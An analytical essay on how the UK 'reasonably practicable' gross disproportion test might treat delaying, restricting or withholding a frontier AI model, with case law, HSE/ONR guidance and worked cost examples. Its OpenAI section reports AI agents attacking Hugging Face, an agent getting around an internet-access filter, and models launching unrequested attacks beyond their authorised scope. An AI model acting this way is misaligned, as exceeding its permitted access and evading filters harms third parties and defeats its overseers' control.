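# Whether the forgone benefits of delaying or withholding an AI model count as costs under the gross disproportion test

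## What does "reasonably practicable" require in UK safety law?

British law requires employers to reduce the risks of their work "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Regulators and engineers usually express this standard as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer may omit a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This gross disproportion test goes back to a 1949 judgment about a death in a coal mine, and it now applies in workplaces as different as warehouses and nuclear power stations.

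The result of the gross disproportion test depends heavily on what counts as sacrifice. For a guard rail this is usually easy to settle, because somebody has to buy and fit the rail. For a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), the safety measure may be to delay or withhold release, and the sacrifice is almost entirely benefits that people would otherwise have had. Whether these forgone benefits count depends on how that test, which judges and regulators developed for mines, chemical plants and reactors, is interpreted.

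### The duties in the 1974 Act, and who must prove what

The main statute is the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Under section 2(1), employers must protect their employees' health, safety and welfare at work so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 2(2) lists examples of what this includes, such as safe plant, training and supervision. Section 3(1) requires an employer to conduct its "undertaking" so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, people who do not work for it are not exposed to risks to their health or safety.

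In *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, says section 3 applies only if there is a dutyholder (an employer or a self-employed person), a risk to the health or safety of somebody outside its workforce, and a link between that risk and the way the dutyholder runs its "undertaking", meaning its enterprise or business. Nobody has to be harmed for section 3 to apply. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, as HSE notes in its principles for judging ALARP. HSE limits the duty to hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, and to risks that the dutyholder can control or whose consequences it can mitigate. An unlikely event such as an earthquake may still count if its consequences would be bad enough.

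Breach of these duties is a crime, but unusually, section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused in a written answer recorded in Hansard, on the grounds that defendants will already have considered, as part of their duty, what means were practicable. When nobody can say how large a risk is, the lack of evidence therefore counts against the dutyholder, who has to show that the next safety measure was not worth taking.

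### Edwards v National Coal Board

Parliament did not define "reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act, and the usual definition comes from an older civil case. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from the side and killed him. The side had no timber or lining to hold it up, and it contained a "glassy slant", a smooth, slippery surface that does not bind to the rock next to it. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines.

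The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. In a widow's successful claim against the Board, the Court of Appeal had to decide what that proof involved. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and escapes liability if the sacrifice outweighs the risk so grossly that the risk is "insignificant" beside it. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

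The test favours safety because an owner who omits a measure must prove that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must still take a measure that costs somewhat more than the risk seems to justify. If the evidence leaves in doubt whether the disproportion is gross, the owner has failed to prove its defence.

Edwards was a claim for damages under a different Act, and the general duties of the 1974 Act create no right to bring a civil claim. But the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* finds that pre-1974 cases still shape how lawyers understand the phrase, and HSE calls Edwards the key case on a point where the courts have given little guidance.

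### Gross disproportion and the disproportion factor

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a firm adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's newer staff, instead says the dutyholder must adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million is obviously grossly disproportionate if it spares five workers bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and HSE accepts that there is no simple formula for making them.

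Where a dutyholder does put figures on both sides, it needs some way of expressing "gross" as a number. This is the disproportion factor, the number of times cost must exceed safety benefit before the dutyholder may leave the measure out:

cost of the measure ÷ value of the risk it removes > disproportion factor

Suppose a measure costs £5 million and removes risk worth £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it because its cost is five times its benefit. Under the gross disproportion test, the dutyholder may also reject it if the disproportion factor is 3, but must adopt it if the factor is 10. The best-known factors come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is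 higher.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, still gives these figures in the October 2025 issue of *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its guide for inspectors. (The guide wrongly cites section 2(2) of the Act for the duty to the public, which is in section 3.) According to HSE, the nuclear inspectors took Locke's figures as their starting point, and inspectors of other hazardous installations used similar rules of thumb.

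No court has set a number for the disproportion factor. HSE has no algorithm for one either, and asks inspectors to judge case by case. HSE's view is that the factor should rise with the risk. It cites Tucker's remark in Edwards in support, but concedes that no authoritative case law considers the question. Asquith's wording also fits poorly with the low end of the range, since a risk worth half the cost of removing it is hardly "insignificant" beside that cost. The factors are best read as a working convention among regulators, and a judge could choose a higher or lower one. The word "gross" has also drawn judicial criticism, in Baker v Quantum Clothing.

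### Good practice comes before arithmetic

Most dutyholders never calculate a disproportion factor. They follow relevant good practice, which HSE defines as the standards for controlling a risk that it has recognised as satisfying the law when dutyholders apply them properly to their own case. If a recognised standard exists for guarding a type of machine, an inspector will compare the firm's guard with that standard and normally look no further. The firm need not weigh cost against risk again, because that was done when the standard was set.

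ONR describes good practice as a regulatory policy concept with no basis in legislation, although approved codes of practice, one of its sources, do have special legal standing. "Good" here means good enough to meet the duty, and best practice may go beyond what the law requires. A few firms with unusually high standards do not raise the legal minimum for everyone else. Following a universal industry practice is not a defence either, because HSE warns that such a practice may still fall short of ALARP.

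A dutyholder cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from relevant good practice, unless it can show that its alternative is at least as effective. The analysis is also not enough by itself to show that risk has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, and it cannot justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering.

A new technology may have no recognised practice. HSE expects the dutyholder to follow existing good practice as far as it goes and then consider what else it could do, and HSE presumes that it will take those further measures. The comparison of risk and sacrifice then has to start from first principles. ONR asks what more the dutyholder could do to reduce the risk, and why it should not do so. A frontier AI model presumably falls into this category, so the definition of sacrifice matters more for an AI developer than for a firm that can point to an approved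 code.

### Three regions of tolerability

Alongside the legal duty, regulators use a framework called the tolerability of risk. HSE first published it for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other hazards in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The framework sorts risks into three regions.

HSE treats the highest risks as unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. As a guideline, this region begins at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Risks below about 1 in a million a year are broadly acceptable, and most people would regard them as trivial in daily life. Risks between these two regions are tolerable, meaning that people put up with them to secure some benefit, provided that somebody has assessed the risk properly and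 keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE also treats it as intolerable if an accident that could kill 50 or more people at a single major industrial site has a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year. It derived that figure from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions against applying the figure directly to very different kinds of hazard.

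Benefits are an explicit part of this framework. HSE's examples are employment, lower production costs, personal convenience, and supplies of electricity, food and water. This does not mean a dutyholder may set the same benefits against a particular safety measure, because the framework deals with whether society is willing to live with an activity. HSE also wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions, not to tell dutyholders what they need to do. ONR insists that the legal duty is separate, so a risk can be unacceptable even though the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and an operator whose risk is broadly acceptable may still be in breach because it has left out a cheap precaution. The electricity from a power station helps to explain why the public tolerates the station, but that does not settle whether the operator can cite it as a reason to refuse a better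 valve.

### The price of a death, and a worked example

Comparing a safety measure's benefit with its cost in pounds requires a price for the harm it prevents. British regulators use the value of preventing a fatality, which HSE put at about £1 million in 2001 prices, following the transport department's figure for road schemes. This value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what a life is worth. If 100,000 people will each pay about £10 to cut their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they will pay £1 million for a change expected to save one of them. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

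HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the method to an imaginary chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. Analysts put the likelihood of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life. The values below are in 2003 prices. HSE calculates the last column directly, and the column before it shows the harm from an explosion before it is multiplied by that probability.

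| Harm | People | Value per person | Cost if the explosion happens | Expected cost over 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £60,000 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £37,134,000 | £9,283 |

Removing the risk entirely is therefore worth £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, and takes 10 as the upper end because the explosion's consequences would be so severe. The company might then have to spend up to about £93,000 on a measure that eliminated the risk. With Locke's factor of 2, the maximum would be under £19,000, and the company would have to justify using the lower factor.

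The answer is small for an accident that would kill 20 people because the accident is so unlikely. Over the plant's life the expected number of deaths is 0.005, and the disproportion factor multiplies that by ten at most. The result is also only as good as the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were ten times higher, the ceiling would be ten times higher too, at about £930,000. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Suppose that is so here, and that a measure costs £150,000. The cost is about 16 times the benefit, which exceeds the limit of 10 by a factor of only 1.6. HSE would not find that a compelling reason to leave the measure out unless the company had already used the most pessimistic inputs.

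The example is a rough first check. It ignores inflation and discounting, and it counts only casualties, although HSE would also count the savings from avoiding evacuation, emergency services and decontamination. A neighbour who was certain to die if the explosion happened would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a tenth of the guideline limit for the public and ten times the broadly acceptable level. That puts the risk in the tolerable region, where the company must still look for reasonably practicable ways to reduce it.

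### Why a pause raises the question for AI

The gross disproportion test is hard to apply to a pause on an AI model because it is unclear which losses count as costs. A developer that holds a model back spends little on equipment, but it gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, and other people wait longer for the model's benefits. If all these losses count, they could total billions of pounds, and a pause would be grossly disproportionate unless it removed a very large risk. If none count, a pause costs almost nothing and a developer could hardly ever refuse one. As of October 2026, no UK statute appears to apply the test specifically to the release of a frontier model. The general duty in section 3 might cover one, since HSE calls the section's scope very broad, relying on a policy to decide when to enforce it, and a developer with staff in Britain is an employer conducting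 an undertaking. But the Act is concerned with health and safety, so it would not cover a model's financial or political harms, and a court would ultimately have to decide on the facts whether the duty covered a release that endangered people's health. Until a court or Parliament settles the point, the test is mainly a standard that developers and regulators could choose to adopt for AI, and anyone who adopts it has to decide which losses to count.

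## Is delaying or withholding a model a safety measure at all?

The gross disproportion test weighs a risk against the measures that would avert it, so the losses from a pause can count as sacrifice only if pausing is such a measure. The 1974 Act leaves some doubt about this, because section 3 governs how an employer conducts its undertaking and could be read as allowing the employer to carry on as long as it does so carefully. In negligence cases, however, judges have accepted that the precautions required of an employer may include stopping work altogether.

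### What judges have said about stopping

In *Latimer v AEC* (1953) the House of Lords considered whether a company should have closed its 15-acre factory. According to Lord Porter, an exceptionally heavy storm flooded the works one afternoon in August 1950. The water mixed with an oily liquid used to cool the machines and left a slippery film on the floor. The company put 40 men to work cleaning up and spread all its sawdust, about three tons, but this did not cover the whole floor. An hour into the night shift, a machine operator named Latimer slipped while loading a barrel onto a trolley, and the barrel crushed his ankle.

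The trial judge found that the company had done all it could to the floor, but still held it negligent for not closing the factory, or at least the dangerous part of it. The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Tucker accepted that a prudent employer might have to take such a drastic step "if the peril to his employees is sufficiently grave", but he saw no evidence of such a peril, since nobody else had slipped or complained. Lord Asquith thought the risk too small to justify closing. The gross disproportion test is based on remarks Tucker and Asquith made in Edwards four years earlier.

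Nobody at the trial had examined what closing the factory would have cost. Latimer's lawyers had not argued that it should have closed, and the judge raised the point himself in the final speeches, after the evidence had ended. Porter said he could not reach a final view without knowing how serious a shutdown would have been, how important the factory's work was, and whether the company could have closed only part of the site.

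Two years before Latimer, in *Bolton v Stone*, the law lords Porter, Normand and colleagues (1951) held that a cricket club had not been negligent when a ball struck a Miss Stone on the road outside her house. The batsman had hit it nearly 100 yards, over a fence whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch. Players had hit balls into the road only about six times in 38 years, and the Lords considered the chance of injury too slight for the club to be liable. Lord Reid asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable man, looking at it from the point of view of safety, would have thought it right to do nothing. Stewart (2020) quoted this test in *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council*, after another cricket ball injured a walker in a London park. Reid thought *Bolton* was close to the borderline, and added that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk,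 they should not play it there at all.

On Reid's approach, losing the cricket does not justify continuing to play once the risk is substantial. Porter's remarks in Latimer allow the cost of stopping more weight. Neither case settles how the 1974 Act applies, because both concern negligence, the civil law on compensating people for harm caused by carelessness. Latimer had to prove that a reasonable employer would have closed the factory, so the missing evidence about the cost of closure counted against him. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the employer would have to prove that closing was not reasonably practicable, so the same lack of evidence would count against the employer. The more basic point, that stopping counts as a precaution, probably does apply under the Act.

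Some statutory duties do not allow safety to be weighed against what compliance would sacrifice. In *Summers v Frost* (1955) a fitter injured himself on a factory grinding wheel. LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (2018), a summary for students, describes a wheel with a hood over its upper part and some of the stone exposed. The Factories Act 1937 required employers to fence dangerous machinery securely, and the company argued that a securely fenced wheel would be unusable. ICLR's law report, *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955), summarises the issue as "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable". The House of Lords held the company liable because the duty was absolute, which made the loss of the wheel irrelevant.

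Absolute duties do not always help the injured person, since judges may read them narrowly. Latimer also relied on the 1937 Act, which required employers to maintain their floors properly. The Lords rejected that claim, holding that the duty did not cover a temporary film of oil on a sound floor. Parliament could write an absolute rule for AI, such as a ban on releasing any model that fails a specified test. Arguments about such a rule would concern what the test covered, and the model's benefits would be irrelevant.

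### What HSE would require

On the 1974 Act itself, HSE is wary of using the ALARP test to stop a business. It believes that, depending on the circumstances, it could not reject a design that is essential to the "very essence or ethos of the business" if doing so would prevent the undertaking from going ahead. It could only ask how to reduce that design's risks as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects this to be rare, because a business can usually achieve its purpose in several ways. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, made the related point that operators would run out of ways to reduce risk, short of shutting the plant down completely, in only a minority of cases.

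Whether HSE's exception applies to an AI developer depends largely on how one describes its undertaking. If the undertaking is selling AI models, a developer that withholds its newest one can usually carry on with the others, and the exception would not apply. If the undertaking is selling that particular model, withholding it ends the undertaking. The broader description seems more natural for a large company with several models on sale than for a start-up with one.

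### Four kinds of delay and withholding

People use "pause" for several decisions that the test would treat differently. The table lists four of them, with the safety measure in each and what the developer should compare it with.

| Decision | The safety measure | The comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay to install a safeguard | The safeguard, with the delay as part of its cost | Release on the planned date without the safeguard |
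| Delay to finish testing | The test, and whatever the developer would do in response to it | Release on the evidence already available |
| Release of a restricted version | The restriction | Release of the full version |
| Indefinite withholding | Not carrying on the activity | Release of the safest version that is still worth releasing |

The comparisons need some defending, because HSE tells its inspectors to measure risk and sacrifice from "the present situation". This is straightforward for a plant already running, but for a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, the present situation is no release and no risk from release, so a delay would not reduce risk. For an installation still being built, HSE instead starts from an option known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. That seems the closer analogy. The developer would start from a release with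 the safeguards it already applies to its current models, then ask whether it should do more, including delaying the release.

A delay to install a safeguard is the easiest of the four to fit into existing guidance, because it resembles shutting a plant to fit a valve. HSE counts the cost of a temporary shutdown but expects the dutyholder to minimise it, for instance by doing the work during planned maintenance. A measure that would not justify its own shutdown may still be reasonably practicable then. Likewise, a developer that could have built a safeguard during training would struggle to present the whole delay as a necessary cost. ONR also notes that a simple measure can sometimes give early protection while a more complete one is under way. For a model, that might mean opening access to a small group of vetted users first.

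Releasing a restricted version of a model is more like fitting a guard that makes a machine run slower. HSE allows the dutyholder to count the lost productivity, but because the machine still runs, the cost is only the difference in output. ONR expects dutyholders to consider partial options of this kind, and combinations of them, when full implementation is not reasonably practicable.

The result for indefinite withholding can depend on which alternative withholding is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full release would cause £100 million of expected harm. Restricting the model would cost £50 million and remove £90 million of that harm, while withholding it would cost £800 million and remove all of it. Suppose also that both costs count in full as sacrifice, an assumption disputed in later sections, and that the disproportion factor is 10.

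If restricting and withholding the model are both compared with full release, withholding costs 8 times the harm it removes, which is below the limit of 10. HSE says a dutyholder must choose the option with the lowest remaining risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, so the developer would have to withhold the model. But restricting the model costs less than the harm it prevents, so it is plainly reasonably practicable, and HSE's rule for new installations would make the restricted version the starting point. Withholding would then cost a further £750 million to remove the last £10 million of harm, a ratio of 75, and the developer could release the restricted version. An unreleased model looks more like a new installation, which favours the second calculation. For a model already on sale without restrictions, HSE's rule about the present situation points to the first calculation,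 which makes the case for withdrawing the model look stronger than it should.

### When waiting for a test reduces risk

Testing a model reduces risk only if some possible result would lead the developer to act differently, whether by cancelling the release, repairing the model or adding a safeguard.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 1 in 10 chance that its model has a dangerous flaw, which would cause £100 million of harm over ten months on the market. A test lasting one month would detect the flaw 8 times in 10, and the developer would then repair it. The expected benefit of running the test before release is:

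0.1 × 0.8 × £100 million = £8 million

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to accept a delay costing up to £80 million. But if the developer would release the model whatever the test found, the benefit of the delay is close to zero, because it only postpones the harm.

The developer might also release the model now and run the test at the same time. If the test found the flaw after a month, the developer could withdraw the model and still prevent nine tenths of the harm. Waiting would then be worth only a further £0.8 million, and the most the developer would have to spend on it would fall to £8 million. This assumes that the harm builds up evenly and that withdrawal works. These assumptions don't hold for a flaw that could cause a sudden disaster, or for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have been published for anyone to download.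 In those cases the full £8 million benefit depends on testing before release. False alarms add to the sacrifice by delaying safe models.

A developer covered by the Act could weigh forgone benefits against extra testing, but not against the testing it needs to make an adequate risk assessment. Employers have a separate duty to carry out a suitable and sufficient assessment of their risks, and HSE does not let a dutyholder use cost-benefit analysis to argue against a statutory duty. It would be hard to settle how much testing an adequate assessment needs for a new kind of model. ONR expects the effort put into an assessment to be in proportion to the risk, with more detail where the risk is novel or complex.

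### When the risk is unacceptable

The weighing described so far assumes that the risk is tolerable. Under its guidance on ageing nuclear facilities, ONR expects an operator to stop operating a facility if ONR judges the risk intolerable, unless there is no safer alternative. The exception matters because stopping can be dangerous too. In decommissioning, for instance, ONR expects operators to compare the added risk of dismantling a facility with the risk of leaving it alone. An unreleased AI model would seldom qualify for the exception, since keeping it on the developer's own servers will usually be safer than releasing it. A model that hospitals depend on might qualify, because switching it off suddenly could hurt patients.

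HSE does not allow cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, and that rule applies here. Its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites more bluntly required operators to reduce such a risk almost regardless of cost, which implied a very high or even infinite disproportion factor. Forgone benefits then don't affect the dutyholder's calculation, because no realistic figure for them would change the answer. They might count again if a regulator or minister found exceptional reasons to let the activity continue, but a developer could hardly make that decision for itself.

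A model could kill thousands of people a year and still fall below HSE's limit on the risk to any member of the public. That limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, which would mean about 6,900 deaths a year on average if all of Britain's roughly 69 million people were exposed to it. HSE has a much stricter criterion for industrial accidents that could kill 50 or more people, but UK law sets no equivalent for AI. ONR can also back its expectation with the conditions of a nuclear site licence, whereas a developer needs no such licence to release a model in Britain.

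### OpenAI's pauses and restrictions in 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, made several of these kinds of decisions between August and October 2026. They show how the categories work in practice, although OpenAI was not applying the UK test.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra, its forthcoming flagship model, where that work did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Axios (August 2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, then reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare OpenAI's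 latest models for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run of this training stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

The two-week pause is best classed as a delay to install a safeguard if OpenAI used the time to improve its controls, as its earlier insistence on strengthened controls suggests. Unlike in a delayed release, the danger arose inside the company, from agents that could reach other people's computers before any customer had used the model. The pause is therefore closer to a plant shutdown than the other cases here are. Stopping training for two weeks removes the risk only for those two weeks, so any lasting reduction has to come from the new controls.

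OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access. Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. This is a clearer example of a delay to install a safeguard, because restarting depends on the safeguard. But the pause has no fixed end, and it would become withholding if OpenAI never became confident enough to resume.

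The limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber features are a restricted release. Axios (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that on 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and said only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The generally released version refuses advanced cyber requests. The sacrifice is therefore the value of those features to everyone outside the test group, and does not include Astra's other benefits. OpenAI also planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026), so for some users the restriction is a delay.

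It is harder to say how much risk the limits remove. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a pre-release Astra in simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Estimating the filters' effect would also require the rate with them switched on. Refusing users' requests for help with hacking might not stop a model from attacking on its own initiative.

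OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Testing is valuable because it can change release decisions, and here it evidently did. The decision counts as withholding while OpenAI sets no new date, and would become a delay to install a safeguard if OpenAI corrected the behaviour and then released the model. Since GPT-6 Astra remains available, the public loses only the improvements GPT-6.1 would have offered over it. Under the UK test, OpenAI would also have to consider releasing a restricted GPT-6.1, perhaps one that could answer questions but not operate other software. If that version removed most of the risk, the case for withholding the model entirely would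 rest on the remaining risk.

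## Does the developer's lost revenue count?

Income a developer loses by holding back a model is part of the sacrifice, but HSE and ONR let a dutyholder count only some of it. How much counts depends mainly on whether the income is lost permanently or only delayed. In the invented example below, the same ten-week delay costs £160 million if the income is lost permanently and about £5.6 million if it arrives later.

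### Which losses HSE and ONR allow

The main rules are in HSE's cost-benefit checklist. The dutyholder may count what it spends on installing and running a safety measure. It may also count business losses from shutting the plant solely to put the measure in place, and production losses that continue afterwards, for instance because the new equipment needs more maintenance. The costs must be the dutyholder's own, so losses to its customers and the public don't count.

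HSE counts as sacrifice only the costs that the dutyholder cannot recover. If a measure stops production for a month, the dutyholder may count only that month's output. But if a plant's life depends on running time rather than calendar time, the stoppage only delays that output, because the plant can run for an extra month at the end. HSE's example is an oil or gas field, where oil left in the ground while engineers work on the platform can be extracted later. The operator may then count only "interest" on the delayed production, an allowance for operating costs during the work, and any increase in operating costs at the end of the field's life.

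The dutyholder must also deduct from the measure's cost any money it saves them, such as lower running costs or avoided damage to their own plant. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a now-withdrawn HSE circular for inspectors of hazardous installations, called the remaining cost the "net sacrifice". HSE's current guidance still requires the deduction. Savings reduce the cost pound for pound, whereas the disproportion factor multiplies safety benefits. With a factor of 10, preventing £1 million of harm to the public would justify spending up to £10 million, while preventing £1 million of damage to the dutyholder's equipment would justify only £1 million.

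HSE expects its inspectors to challenge inflated cost claims. The dutyholder must count only the costs necessary and sufficient for the safety measure, without "deluxe" extras, and must show that they relate only to safety. If lost production is a strong reason for refusing a measure, the dutyholder should also show that better scheduling would not change the balance of costs and benefits.

ONR follows HSE's guidance and accepts lost profit as a cost, for example when a safety measure requires a power station to stop generating. If the measure only moves or lengthens an outage that would have happened anyway, the operator may count just the extra expense. ONR also disregards whether the dutyholder can afford the measure, so a developer that loses money overall would face the same test as any other.

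### What a delayed model would have earned

A developer that delays a model usually has an older one on sale, so it loses only the income the new model would have added from new customers, higher prices or heavier use. Most existing customers probably keep paying in the meantime. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what happened to open-source applications when AI companies withdrew the models they relied on. Among the software changes that named a replacement, only 8% switched to another company's model, and another 16% added a second supplier. But these programmers had lost a model they were already using, and customers waiting for a better one may be quicker to leave.

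Outsiders can hardly measure the income a new model adds. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, had revenue figures only for OpenAI as a whole, so they estimated GPT-5's revenue by counting everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August to December 2025. The total, about $6 billion or roughly $330 million a week, included sales of older models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI could have kept selling if GPT-5 had been late. A developer that presented its total revenue as the cost of a delay would therefore greatly overstate the sacrifice. To give a more accurate figure, it would have to disclose its accounts for individual models.

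The cost of running the new model is also deducted from the lost revenue. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's computing bill for serving its models in those months at about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. Pay, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research spending. But OpenAI would have gone on paying its staff and rent during a delay, so its loss would have been closer to gross profit than to operating profit. A developer saves the computing cost only if it can cancel the computing or use the machines for something else, such as training.

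Research spending does not belong in the calculation, because the developer has already spent the money. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5, more than twice its gross profit in the following four months. A delay makes such spending harder to recover, but the lost income already includes that effect, so adding the research spending would count the same loss twice.

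ONR's rule about lengthened outages could reduce the figure further. If a safety test takes ten weeks, but the developer would have needed six of them anyway to bring enough computing capacity online, only the other four count. The developer also could not count extra weeks it spends improving the product's speed or features.

A restricted release costs the developer money for as long as the restriction lasts, because the restriction turns away customers and may use extra computing power.

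### Is the income lost or deferred?

HSE's distinction between lost and deferred production fits an AI model awkwardly. A model doesn't wear out with use or run out as an oilfield does. It stops earning when the developer retires it or customers move to something better. Delaying its release defers income only if that end date moves back by the same amount. If the end date doesn't move, each week of delay loses a week's income.

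Competition between the leading models suggests that delaying a release often doesn't move the end date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that pace, a model released ten weeks late might never lead. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found similar turnover in usage. Over a year of requests, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models dominated the early months and then lost share to newer models.

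Epoch AI's figures probably exaggerate how often the lead changes, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 against GPT-5's 150.0, although the uncertainty range around each score was nine or ten points wide. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also notes that the gains from one leader to the next have become smaller, which gives customers less reason to switch.

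GPT-5 Pro was an OpenAI model. Going by the dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-pro also lost the lead to newer OpenAI models. When a developer's own next model ends a lead, the developer could have changed the launch date, but it can't control when a competitor launches. Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short period as flagship to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the original GPT-5 within three months.

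Models can also keep earning revenue long after they lose the lead. GPT-4o's lead is not among the six longest that Epoch AI lists, but according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) the model was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. FutureSearch, a research firm, attributes a rise in OpenAI's overall profit margin in 2025 to enterprise deals and a shift towards cheaper older models. Among models that anyone can download, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found older versions in use alongside newer ones. A plausible reason is that companies keep a version they have tested and adapted their software to, although data from a single period cannot show how quickly customers replace models.

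A model's long life does not by itself mean that a delay only defers its income. GPT-4o stopped being the default model on the day GPT-5 came out. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o ten weeks later and GPT-5 on the same date, GPT-4o would have been the default for 381 days instead of 451.

Developers' retirement schedules give mixed evidence on whether a late release shortens a model's time in service. Kim reports that when Google released its Gemini 2.0 models, it gave an earliest shutdown date one year later. If that year runs from release, a delay would push back the earliest shutdown date by the same amount. OpenAI, by contrast, has scheduled GPT-4, o1, o4-mini and several other models to shut down on the same day, 23 October 2026, when GPT-4 will be about 43 months old and o4-mini about 18. If OpenAI had released o4-mini ten weeks later, the model would probably have had ten weeks less in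 service.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on model lifespan, using more than 108,000 papers to trace how researchers adopted 62 language models. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak, and found that lifespan shortened by 23% with each later year of release. Release year predicted lifespan better than a model's size or design did.

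Taken literally, her result means that a ten-week delay would shorten a model's one-year life by about 5%, or two and a half weeks, so most of the income would be deferred rather than lost. But she compared different models, and one released a year later is usually better than its predecessors. A delayed model would face newer competitors without having improved, so it would probably lose more of its life than that. Her data also measure use in research, which may not follow revenue closely.

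When customers buy a model mainly because it is the best available, the developer would probably never recover most of the income it misses during a delay. More of the income may be only deferred if companies build the model into their own products and then leave it alone, because a customer who starts ten weeks late may also stop ten weeks late. The same model can have both kinds of customer, so a careful calculation would treat them separately.

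### A worked example

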